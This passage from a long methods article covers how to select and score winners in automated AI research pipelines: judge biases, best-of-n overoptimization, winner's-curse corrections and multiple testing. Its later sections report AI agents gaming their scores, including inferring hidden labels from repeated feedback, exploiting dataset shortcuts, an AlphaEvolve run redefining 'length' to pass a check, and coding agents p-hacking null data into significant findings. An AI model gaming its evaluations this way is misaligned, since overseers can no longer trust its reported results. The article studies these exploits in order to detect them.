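| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and these differences were statistically significant. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but with so few projects, those gaps were not significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but does not establish that they were worse.

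Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed the method would work and rated it accordingly. When reviewers could see results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons and high costs. The people executing the ideas changed only experimental details, about three per project. In six AI projects, they used a cheaper automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human raters, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

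The correlations reported in an appendix matter more for anyone running a pipeline. An idea's overall ratings before and after the project was carried out had a correlation of −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For excitement, the AI figure was −0.32, so the AI ideas that reviewers first found most exciting tended to score lower on excitement afterwards. These estimates are very uncertain. With 24 projects, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.3, and reviewers' disagreements about the finished papers also bias the estimate towards zero. But if the true correlation were 0.1, choosing the top-rated of 100 ideas would improve expected quality by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

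All the ideas were about prompting, where methods are easy to try but their results are hard to predict. Readers may judge ideas more accurately in a field with firmer theory.

### A machine reviewer and a paper that passed

The AI Scientist goes further than the co-scientist by producing the whole paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it creates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data and writes up the results. The company Sakana AI and its academic partners also built an automated reviewer to score the papers. In the 2024 version, a language model filled in a conference review form five times, and the system combined the reviews into one decision. On 500 ICLR submissions, it distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones with 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for human reviewers.

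When Si and colleagues tried that reviewer on their research ideas, it scored 43.3 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison is a little unfair, because the reviewer's makers designed it for finished papers. The low score still suggests that much of what a reviewer relies on is in the results section.

The team also had human judges assess the AI Scientist's work by submitting three of its papers, with the organisers' permission, to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". Reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew all three after the reviews. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* reports that the workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions. If each of three papers had that chance, at least one would be accepted 97 per cent of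 the time, so one in three is a modest result. Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, called the papers "okay but not great", and their faults included invented references and duplicated figures.

A paper took up to 15 hours to produce and cost about $140. At that price, a pipeline could keep submitting papers until one was accepted, and the acceptance would be weak evidence of quality unless the reader also knew how many were rejected.

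### The same judge a few weeks later

Pipelines that rely on human ratings usually collect them once and treat them as the truth. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether such ratings stay the same. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate a set of seven ideas in their own fields, then a second set typically about three weeks later. In each set, six ideas came from an AI. The seventh came from a recent published paper and was the same both times, but nobody told the researchers this.

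The two ratings of the repeated idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to show with confidence that their opinion had changed. The repeated idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the margin of error runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no increase. The study is therefore better evidence that individual judges are inconsistent than that their standards drift in one direction. The weight that researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed about the same.

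The study also shows how easily a pipeline can appear to improve. Between the two rounds, the researchers tuned a model judge to match the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas from the same pool of 100. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the score of the idea repeated unchanged in both rounds had risen by more than that. After correcting for this rise, the difference was −0.16, with a margin of error of about ±0.6. A small real improvement is still possible, but without the repeated idea the researchers would have had no reason to doubt the 0.29-point gain.

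### Bias, noise and selection

A judge's errors include random error and bias. Random error differs with each reading, so averaging several readings reduces it, and the later correction for the number of candidates deals with what is left. Bias is an error in a consistent direction, so averaging more readings by the same judge does not remove it.

Model judges have well-documented biases towards longer answers, a confident and polished style, and text they wrote themselves. Some also favour whichever answer they read first. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias in 2023 by padding answers with reworded copies of points they already contained. Two of the three models preferred the padded answer 91 per cent of the time, while GPT-4, the strongest of the three, did so 9 per cent of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites findings that model-written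 reviews of research concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. A judge that reviews ideas this way would steer a pipeline towards safe ones.

A more consistent judge isn't necessarily a better one. Si and colleagues warn that replacing human reviewers with a model may only replace random error with bias. This can make a pipeline's results worse, because selection amplifies bias. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with both quality and length, and quality and length are unrelated. The winner among 100 candidates will be about one standard deviation better than average and one standard deviation longer, or roughly 230 extra words for the AI proposals in Si's study. Selection amplifies human judges' biases too, and the winners will tend to contain the errors that the judge misses.

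### How far selection moves the output

There is an exact formula for how strongly picking the best of *n* outputs changes what a generator produces. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 when they are the same:

```
divergence = ln n − (n − 1) / n
```

To derive this, let *u* be the share of the generator's outputs that the judge scores below a given output. For a single random output, every value of *u* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of *n*, the probability density of *u* is n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n.

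For 100 outputs, the divergence is 4.6 − 0.99, or about 3.6. The formula doesn't depend on how good the judge is, so the choice of judge affects the direction in which the output shifts but not the size of the shift.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what such shifts do to quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let one large model that scores chatbot answers stand for the truth and trained smaller models to imitate it. Then they selected answers using a small model and scored the winners with the large one. As selection grew stronger, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-*n*, the true gain followed this curve:

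```
true gain = d × (α − β × d),   where d = √divergence
```

Here α describes how useful the judge is at first and β how quickly it starts to mislead. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Candidates (*n*) | Divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.38 |

The result is best at about 150 candidates. Adding more makes it worse, but slowly, because divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In the experiments, larger judges and judges trained on more data did better under the same selection pressure.

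Later work found that the decline is not inevitable. Kwa and colleagues showed that it depends partly on how heavy the tails of the judge's errors are. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues combined several scoring models so that an answer ranked well only if every model scored it highly, which nearly removed the decline for best-of-*n*. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, found that such groups helped but did not solve the problem, because the models shared some errors. Groups of models with separate initial training did better than groups whose models differed only in the final stage of training.

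All this work was on chatbot answers, so it doesn't show where the peak is for research ideas. An operator can look for it by having a more trusted judge rate the winners from batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 ideas. If the trusted ratings stop rising while the pipeline's own scores keep going up, the extra candidates are raising the scores without improving the winning ideas.

### Setting up and checking a judge

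The people running a pipeline can reduce these problems by setting the criteria before any candidates exist. In the 2024 study, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). If feasibility matters, it is safer to rate each quality separately and combine the ratings with weights chosen in advance. Fixed criteria can miss an idea whose merit nobody anticipated, so a judge could be allowed to keep a few such ideas, with a written reason in the search log.

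Judges should also come from different sources, since a judge from the generator's own model family may favour the generator's style. A model from another developer is better, though models trained on much the same text will still share some errors. A human expert who reviews at least a sample of the ideas adds more. Cases where the judges disagree are a good use of the expert's time.

The judge should not know who or what wrote a candidate, and should see each pair in both orders. Proposals should be in the same style and of similar length. Restyling can change the content, so in the 2024 study the first author checked every rewritten human proposal by hand. Putting a few unchanged ideas into every batch, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, shows whether the judge's standards have changed. The same batch can include a padded copy of an ordinary idea to test for length bias.

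To learn whether a judge can identify good ideas, a team still has to test random samples of both the ideas it accepts and the ideas it rejects. Suppose a judge accepts 50 ideas out of 1,000, and the team tests 20 from each group. If 12 of the accepted ideas work and 2 of the rejected ones do, the judge is useful. If 6 of the accepted ideas work and 5 of the rejected ones do, the judge adds little and has probably rejected about 240 working ideas. Samples of 20 give only a rough answer, since 5 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 10 and 50 per cent. Where successes are rare, the samples must be much larger.

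Such a test is expensive. The 2025 study paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per project, so 40 projects would cost more than $100,000 before computing costs. Agents that can run experiments make the test much cheaper in fields where the work is done on a computer. In other fields, a team can start with a few rejected ideas, chosen at random so that nobody picks the ones that look most promising, and add a few more with each run.

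## Correcting the winner's score for the number of candidates tried

When a program, model or person scores many candidates, the highest score is usually partly due to luck and would probably fall if someone repeated the test on new items. Statisticians call this upward bias the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The average bias depends on how much the candidates differ in true quality, how noisy the test is and how many candidates the pipeline tried.

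### Deriving the overstatement

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out the bias for pipelines in which a language model keeps rewriting its own instructions. In the simplest version of their model, each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves. True quality has a standard deviation of *s* and the error has a standard deviation of *e*. If the two are unrelated, the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The *reliability* of the test is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences:

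```
h² = s² / (s² + e²)
```

On average, the top score among N candidates lies k(N) × √(s² + e²) above the mean, where k(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Only part of that lead is real. A candidate that scores one point above the mean is on average only h² points better than the mean, because h² is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from score. This gives:

```
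apparent advantage = √(s² + e²) × k(N)
true advantage     = h² × √(s² + e²) × k(N)
overstatement      = (1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × k(N)
```

Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will appear in its offspring.

Suppose a pipeline tries 16 candidates whose true accuracy varies by 2 points, and scores them on 16 test items, which gives each score an error of 6 points. Using 64 items would halve the error to 3 points.

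| Test items | Error *e* | Reliability h² | Apparent advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 0.10 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 3 | 0.31 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 256 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

The winner chosen by the worst test has the largest apparent advantage but the smallest true one. Adding candidates is again a poor substitute for improving the test. With 1,000 candidates and 16 items, the apparent advantage rises to 20.5 points, but the true advantage rises only to 2.0. Testing 16 candidates on 64 items gives about the same true advantage with about one-sixteenth as many evaluations.

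If the evaluator makes no random errors, as with cap sets, both *e* and the overstatement are zero. The correction matters when a score is used to estimate performance on a wider class of cases than those tested, or when repeating the test would give a different number.

### Shared errors and reused test items

Hu and Tang's pipelines compare each rewrite with the current instruction, called the incumbent, on the same items. If the incumbent did badly on those items by chance, every rewrite looks better than it is by the same amount. This shared error does not change which rewrite comes first, and it cancels when we compare the winner with the average rewrite. The formulas for that comparison therefore need only the errors that differ between rewrites, which made up about 44 to 60 per cent of the error variance in Hu and Tang's data. If half the variance in the 16-item example were shared,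 the winner's apparent advantage would be 8.3 points and its true advantage 1.5.

The shared error does affect the winner's measured gain over the incumbent, which is the number people usually report. The error averages zero on fresh items, but accepting only positive gains adds its own upward bias. Suppose a single rewrite is really 3 points worse than the incumbent, and the standard error of its measured gain is 3 points. The rewrite will pass about 16 per cent of the time, with an average measured gain of 1.6 points when it does.

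Most pipelines also use the same items in every round. A rewrite that wins partly by luck becomes the new incumbent and keeps its inflated score, which later rewrites have to beat. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. The inflated score may keep out bad changes but may also block real improvements. Their formulas assume fresh items, so they studied reuse by experiment.

### Experiments with self-improvement loops

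Hu and Tang used models from the open Qwen family on three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). In each round, a model wrote four rewrites, and the pipeline kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers then measured real accuracy on 600 items that the pipeline never used.

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, so a noisy test had many chances to accept a harmful one.

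Hu and Tang wrote down the hypotheses for their main study before the first run. The final score exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 reused items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, scores on the 16-item test rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The formula, adjusted for the acceptance rule, predicted the average bias well when no earlier round had used the items. For rewrites accepted in the first round with 16 items, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the researchers observed 9.1. Errors on single tasks could be large. On Banking77, for example, the formula predicted 7.0 points and the researchers observed 12.9. Later winners added less new overstatement than the formula would predict for fresh items (5.2 points instead of 9.7), which is consistent with lock-in, but the additions still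 accumulated over the run.

Larger tests did not always produce better instructions. On TREC, going from 16 items to 256 raised the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but on GSM8K there was no clear improvement. Hu and Tang also examined GEPA, a published tool for optimising instructions. With 16 validation items, its validation score rose by 18.8 points on Banking77, but the real gain was 1.2. GEPA's final instructions were still about as good with 16 items as with 256, because the smaller test let it try about ten times as many candidates. A small test can therefore be reasonable for searching even if it measures the result poorly.

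One obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules:

- McNemar's test, a significance test that uses only the items on which two instructions get different results
- choosing a winner on half the items and accepting it only if it also wins on the other half
- a threshold calculated from pilot runs, which showed how often rewrites help

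The calibrated thresholds improved single decisions on fresh items, but over whole runs none of the three rules beat simply accepting any measured gain. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule ended 2.1 points lower on average and the split test 1.6 points lower, though both differences could be due to chance. McNemar's test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on TREC for the two models tested, because 16 items rarely provide enough evidence to pass it. In eight runs with the smaller model, it accepted two rewrites, compared with 22 when any measured gain was accepted.

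Measuring the final result separately worked better. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 nominally budgeted for a 16-item run. The table compares these separate measurements with the run's own figures, in points.

| Estimate of the gain from a 16-item run | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own score | +10.8 | 15.5 |
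| The run's own score, reduced using reliability | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 64 unused items | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 unused items | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Reducing the score with the formula removed most of the average bias without further testing, but the remaining bias in particular settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The 64-item check had no average bias, but its typical error was nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. It could show that scores from these pipelines generally overstate progress, but often not whether a given run had made any progress. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred unused items. They tested only pipelines that rewrite instructions, so the sizes of the biases and errors may differ for pipelines that evolve programs or training methods.

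### The same bias on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards select winners in the same way, from models that different teams have built. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the overstatement on 14 benchmarks by resampling. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, their method works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
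2. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), because a smaller set of tasks is noisier.

In Xu and colleagues' snapshot, 173 entries competed and two tied for first place at 79.2 per cent. The correction lowered both scores by 0.9 points, which is large compared with the usual margin of victory. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that they could not rank using the benchmark.

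Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction to the winner's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. The two largest corrections were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks. To check the method, the researchers chose winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winners' scores were too high by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after.

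The same method works for a pipeline that logs each candidate's result on every test item. Unlike the simple formula, it accounts for candidates that succeed and fail on the same items. But it treats the list of candidates as fixed, and many pipelines use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Xu and colleagues warn that this can add bias that their correction does not remove. The method can also overcorrect when real differences between models are about as large as the sampling error.

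### Counting the trials

Finance has a long history of this problem, because anyone can test thousands of trading strategies on past prices and show investors only the best. The usual measure of a strategy is its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct this measure for the number of strategies tried. They first calculate how good the best strategy would look if none had any skill:

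```
luck threshold = spread of Sharpe ratios across trials × k(N)
```

If 100 strategies have Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.5, luck alone would produce a best ratio of about 1.25. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that the winner's true ratio exceeds this threshold. The calculation also allows for the length of the track record and for returns that do not follow a bell curve.

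The same threshold can serve as a quick check on a pipeline's winner, but it is too strict if the candidates differ in true quality, because the spread of their scores then includes those differences. The trial count used to set the threshold should be the number of independent trials, as CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, explains in its account of the method. A thousand near-copies of one program count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

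Undercounting the candidates is more dangerous than overcounting them, because it makes the winner look better. The count should include failed runs, pilots, earlier versions of the pipeline and ideas that an agent tested and dropped. If a candidate program itself searches through thousands of options on the same noisy data, those options count too.

### Corrections for multiple testing

Researchers often report a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the candidate were no better than the baseline. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called "significant". *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example that if researchers run 60 tests and nothing has an effect, about three will be significant by chance.

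*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends one of two corrections for most cases. One, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 candidates a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00005 for each. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5 per cent, which suits a pipeline that reports a single winner, but it misses many real but modest improvements.

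The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the average share of false discoveries among the accepted candidates. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts every candidate up to the last one whose p-value is no larger than 0.05 × rank / number of tests. If 40 of 1,000 candidates pass, the 40th must have a p-value of at most 0.002, and on average no more than about two of the 40 should be false. This suits a pipeline that sends a list of molecules to a laboratory, where a few failures are acceptable. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related.

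Both corrections require a list of the tests, which is hard to produce when an agent decides what to test after looking at the data. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked each for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time. Some corrected for multiple testing unprompted, but their results were still invalid because the data had also influenced which tests they included in the correction.

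Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on being able to run an agent again from the beginning. They take the agent's finished analysis and run it on many random subsets of the data. They then restart the agent on some subsets where the analysis looks at least as good as it originally did, and on others where it looks worse. If the agent chooses the same analysis more often when it looks good, the reported p-value is too low. With *p* for that p-value, and *a* and *b* for how often the agent repeats its choice on the good and bad subsets:

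```
corrected p-value = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)
```

If an agent reports a p-value of 0.03 and repeats its choice on 60 per cent of the good subsets and 20 per cent of the bad ones, the corrected p-value is 0.085, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the method brought the rate of false findings close to 5 per cent.

The correction requires many repeat runs, and in some of the experiments choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it. The correction also requires the agent to describe its analysis accurately, and it does not account for a person changing the instructions after seeing results. An agent's stated caution does not replace the correction. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, an agent running GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

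### When later candidates depend on earlier scores

A pipeline that builds on its best candidates gradually fits them to the test items, even if the generator never sees those items. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this effect with 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new records. They picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, and a classifier combining them scored more than 63 per cent on the test set.

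Their remedy is a *reusable holdout*, a program that controls access to the test set by comparing each candidate's training score with its test score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it gives no more results. In the random-label experiment, this prevented the false score of 63 per cent.

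In theory, a reusable holdout can check a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the size of the test set. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitted candidates such a holdout can handle grows only with the square of that size. The formal guarantee also requires a very large test set, about 70 million items for 1,000 candidates, a budget of ten, and scores accurate to 5 points with 95 per cent confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment, so its success shows that the idea can work without the full guarantee.

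*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a simpler mechanism for machine learning competitions. A participant sees a new, rounded score only when a submission beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard stays the same, so the participant can't exploit small random differences. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Parallel agents create the same problem when each has its own best score to beat, so they should share a single best score.

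Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, went further and told research agents only whether each model had improved on the best so far. On eight machine learning tasks, these agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. Limiting the feedback also makes a correction practical. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to the seventh improvement. Allowing for all of them widens the margin of error on 5,000 test items from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

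Agents that saw full scores hardly overfitted in these experiments either. Bertran and colleagues think this is because good strategies are simple. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent given a description of at most 32 tokens and no access to the validation data nearly matched or beat the original result. Test set size probably matters too, since these test sets had at least 5,000 items and Hu and Tang's had between 16 and 256. Reusing a test set is therefore a much smaller worry when it is large, as long as the agents cannot read the test data.

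Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, combined restricted feedback with a correction for every history that could have occurred. The generator learns only which candidate the pipeline accepted, if any. In round *t*, after *p* acceptances, with K candidates per round, their method allows each comparison an error probability of

```
0.05 / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]
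```

where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways the earlier acceptances could have been spread over the rounds. With eight candidates per round, the allowance is about 0.0016 in the first round. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, it has fallen to two in a billion. With probability at least 95 per cent, every change accepted during the whole run is then a real improvement.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a program that classifies land by forest type, with 2,000 reused test items and 30 runs of 200 rounds. Accepting the best measured gain in each round led to 75 false improvements, about a fifth of all accepted changes. Their method accepted none, which made the record of accepted changes more trustworthy, but the final programs were about equally good, with gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points. A Bonferroni correction also avoided false improvements but gained only 2.35 points. It allowed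 each comparison about a 0.00003 chance of a false improvement, even in the first rounds, when large improvements were probably easiest to find.

These results favour strict tests much more than Hu and Tang's do, and the number of items is a likely reason. A strict test rejects nearly everything when it has only 16 items, but can still detect substantial improvements with 2,000. But Sun and colleagues tried only one classification task, and a generator in a harder field may need more information than a list of accepted changes.

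When new test items are practical to obtain, the simplest remedy is to keep some out of the pipeline, choose one winner and score it on them once. That score needs no correction for the number of candidates. If someone scores ten finalists on the items and reports the best, selection biases the score again, now with N = 10. The same problem arises when an AI scientist system chooses its best run by looking at the test results, because those results are no longer an independent test of that run.

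### What a report of a winning result must state

A reader can judge a winning score only if the report gives:

- the total number of candidates scored, not only those in the final run
- the number of test items, how often the pipeline reused them, and whether the generator saw scores, decisions or the items themselves
- the selection rule, and whether anyone changed it after seeing results
- the scores of the winner and the baseline on the items used for selection and on unused items, with margins of error
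- the number of candidates that anyone scored on the unused items
- any correction for selection, with the assumptions behind it.

The report should also make clear what the winner's score is meant to show. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, distinguishes several comparisons that people call the winner's curse. Forecasting results requires knowing how far the score exceeds the winner's true value. Deciding whether to replace an existing method requires a fair comparison with that method. Deciding whether to keep searching also requires knowing how far the winner may fall short of the best candidate, which can't be determined from the winner's corrected score alone.

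When a score is noisy, a report can give the essential facts in a few lines. For example, it might state that the winner was the best of 1,000 candidates scored on the same 64 items, and that it gained 9 points on those items but 3 points, plus or minus 4, when scored once on 500 unused items. The real gain could then be zero.

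## Checking whether a winning idea exploits the score

Correcting for the number of candidates removes luck from a winning score, but it does not detect an exploit. The program that scheduled one transaction in a hundred would get the same excellent score on every run. An overseer therefore needs separate evidence of how the winner got its score. In an Anthropic study released in April 2026, the researchers tried to close loopholes in advance, but their agents still found several that the researchers had not predicted.

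### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak language model train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels the training examples, often wrongly. If the strong model learns to copy those mistakes, it ends up no better than the weak one. A good training method would make the strong model perform as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

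Wen and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

```
PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)
```

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that reaches 65 per cent has a PGR of 0.25, and one that reaches 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75. Dividing by the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling also magnifies noise. With a 20-point gap and 1,000 test items, a standard error of about 1.4 points in the student's accuracy becomes 0.07 in PGR.

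Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. They worked in isolated environments that did not contain the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server and get a PGR back as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, data used for choosing between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many attempts and probably somewhat too high.

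Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. A second team of nine worked without suggestions. To compare the variety of the teams' ideas, the researchers had Claude sort them into eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy, which is 0 bits if all nine agents work on one family and about 3.2 bits if each works on a different one. The second team soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, that team still reached almost three times the human baseline. There was only one team in each condition, so chance may explain part of the difference between them.

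### Transfer to other data and a larger model

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to two other tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematical problems were right and whether programs were. They could adjust numerical settings but not add or remove parts of the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

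That second method may not have exploited anything. It relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. A method can fail on new data because the data lack conditions it needs, and from the score alone this looks the same as an exploit that has stopped working.

A trial with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, on Anthropic's own training system produced a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. They suspect that their way of getting the larger model's opinions was too simple, and they tried only one idea. Still, they found that the agents' ideas tended to depend on features of the models and datasets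 the agents had used to develop them.

### The exploits nobody predicted

The agents found ways to exploit the score even though Wen and colleagues had built their datasets to resist exploitation. On the coding task, for example, the researchers had balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty, so that a student could not guess the label from the difficulty alone.

Some exploits relied on patterns in the data. On the mathematical task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On the coding task, the programs came from several language models, some of which were right more often than others. One agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that had written them. Agents also kept the luckiest of many training runs, as described earlier. Others inferred some of the hidden labels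 from how the PGR changed between submissions. On the coding task, agents also ran the programs against their own tests to see which ones worked.

A lucky training run or an inferred label raises the score without improving the method. Running the programs gives correct predictions and would be sensible in ordinary software work. It counts as an exploit here because the study tested how well a student can learn from a weak teacher, and the problems people most want to solve this way have no test to run. Someone who knew only the score and its accuracy could not have known that anything was wrong.

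Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new and equally unexpected exploits.

### Why submission limits and harder tests did not settle it

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Several of the exploits needed repeated feedback, but under any practical limit the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits appeared. Some exploits need hardly any feedback. For example, an agent that runs the programs can find out which ones work before it submits anything.

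The researchers had also included *out-of-distribution* tests, which use data of a different kind from the training data. The mathematics tests used problems from a well-known competition, and the code tests used harder problems from the same collection as the training data. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well on these tests. Making problems harder doesn't necessarily remove a pattern like "the common answer is usually right".

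Held-out data that lacks the shortcut can expose an exploit very clearly. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three artificial datasets and left them out of a hidden test set. In one dataset, records from the same source, such as one user or device, appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. Across seven agents, judge models classified 57.1 per cent of runs as exploiting a shortcut. On the two tasks that involved predicting a number, the typical prediction error in those runs was 1.005 higher on the hidden test than on the public one, compared with 0.012 higher in the other runs.

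The judges could see the hidden scores, so part of that contrast comes from how they decided what to call an exploit. The test worked because the researchers knew the shortcuts and had removed them. Wen and colleagues did not know the shortcuts in their own work beforehand, and they recommend using several subjects during the search and entirely new datasets afterwards.

### What AlphaEvolve's users noticed

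People who run pipelines often learn about an exploit only after it has fooled them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the study of people working with AlphaEvolve, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". In another case, the pipeline got past a check on the answer's length by defining a new kind of list for which "length" meant something else.

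Before each run, an AI critic compared the set-up with a list of loopholes that AlphaEvolve's developers had already seen. This caught common problems, but exploits still often emerged during the search. The mathematicians learned to launch a short exploratory run, see how it went wrong, rewrite the task and start again. Some also added a second score that counted violations of the rules, so they could look for the best candidate that broke none of them.

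They judged progress by looking at the curve of best scores, to see whether improvements were larger than rounding error, and at pictures of the objects the programs had built. They rarely judged it by reading the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. A mathematician who knows what a good arrangement of points looks like can reject a false one at a glance. This kind of visual check isn't available in fields whose results can't be pictured.

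### Checking a winner

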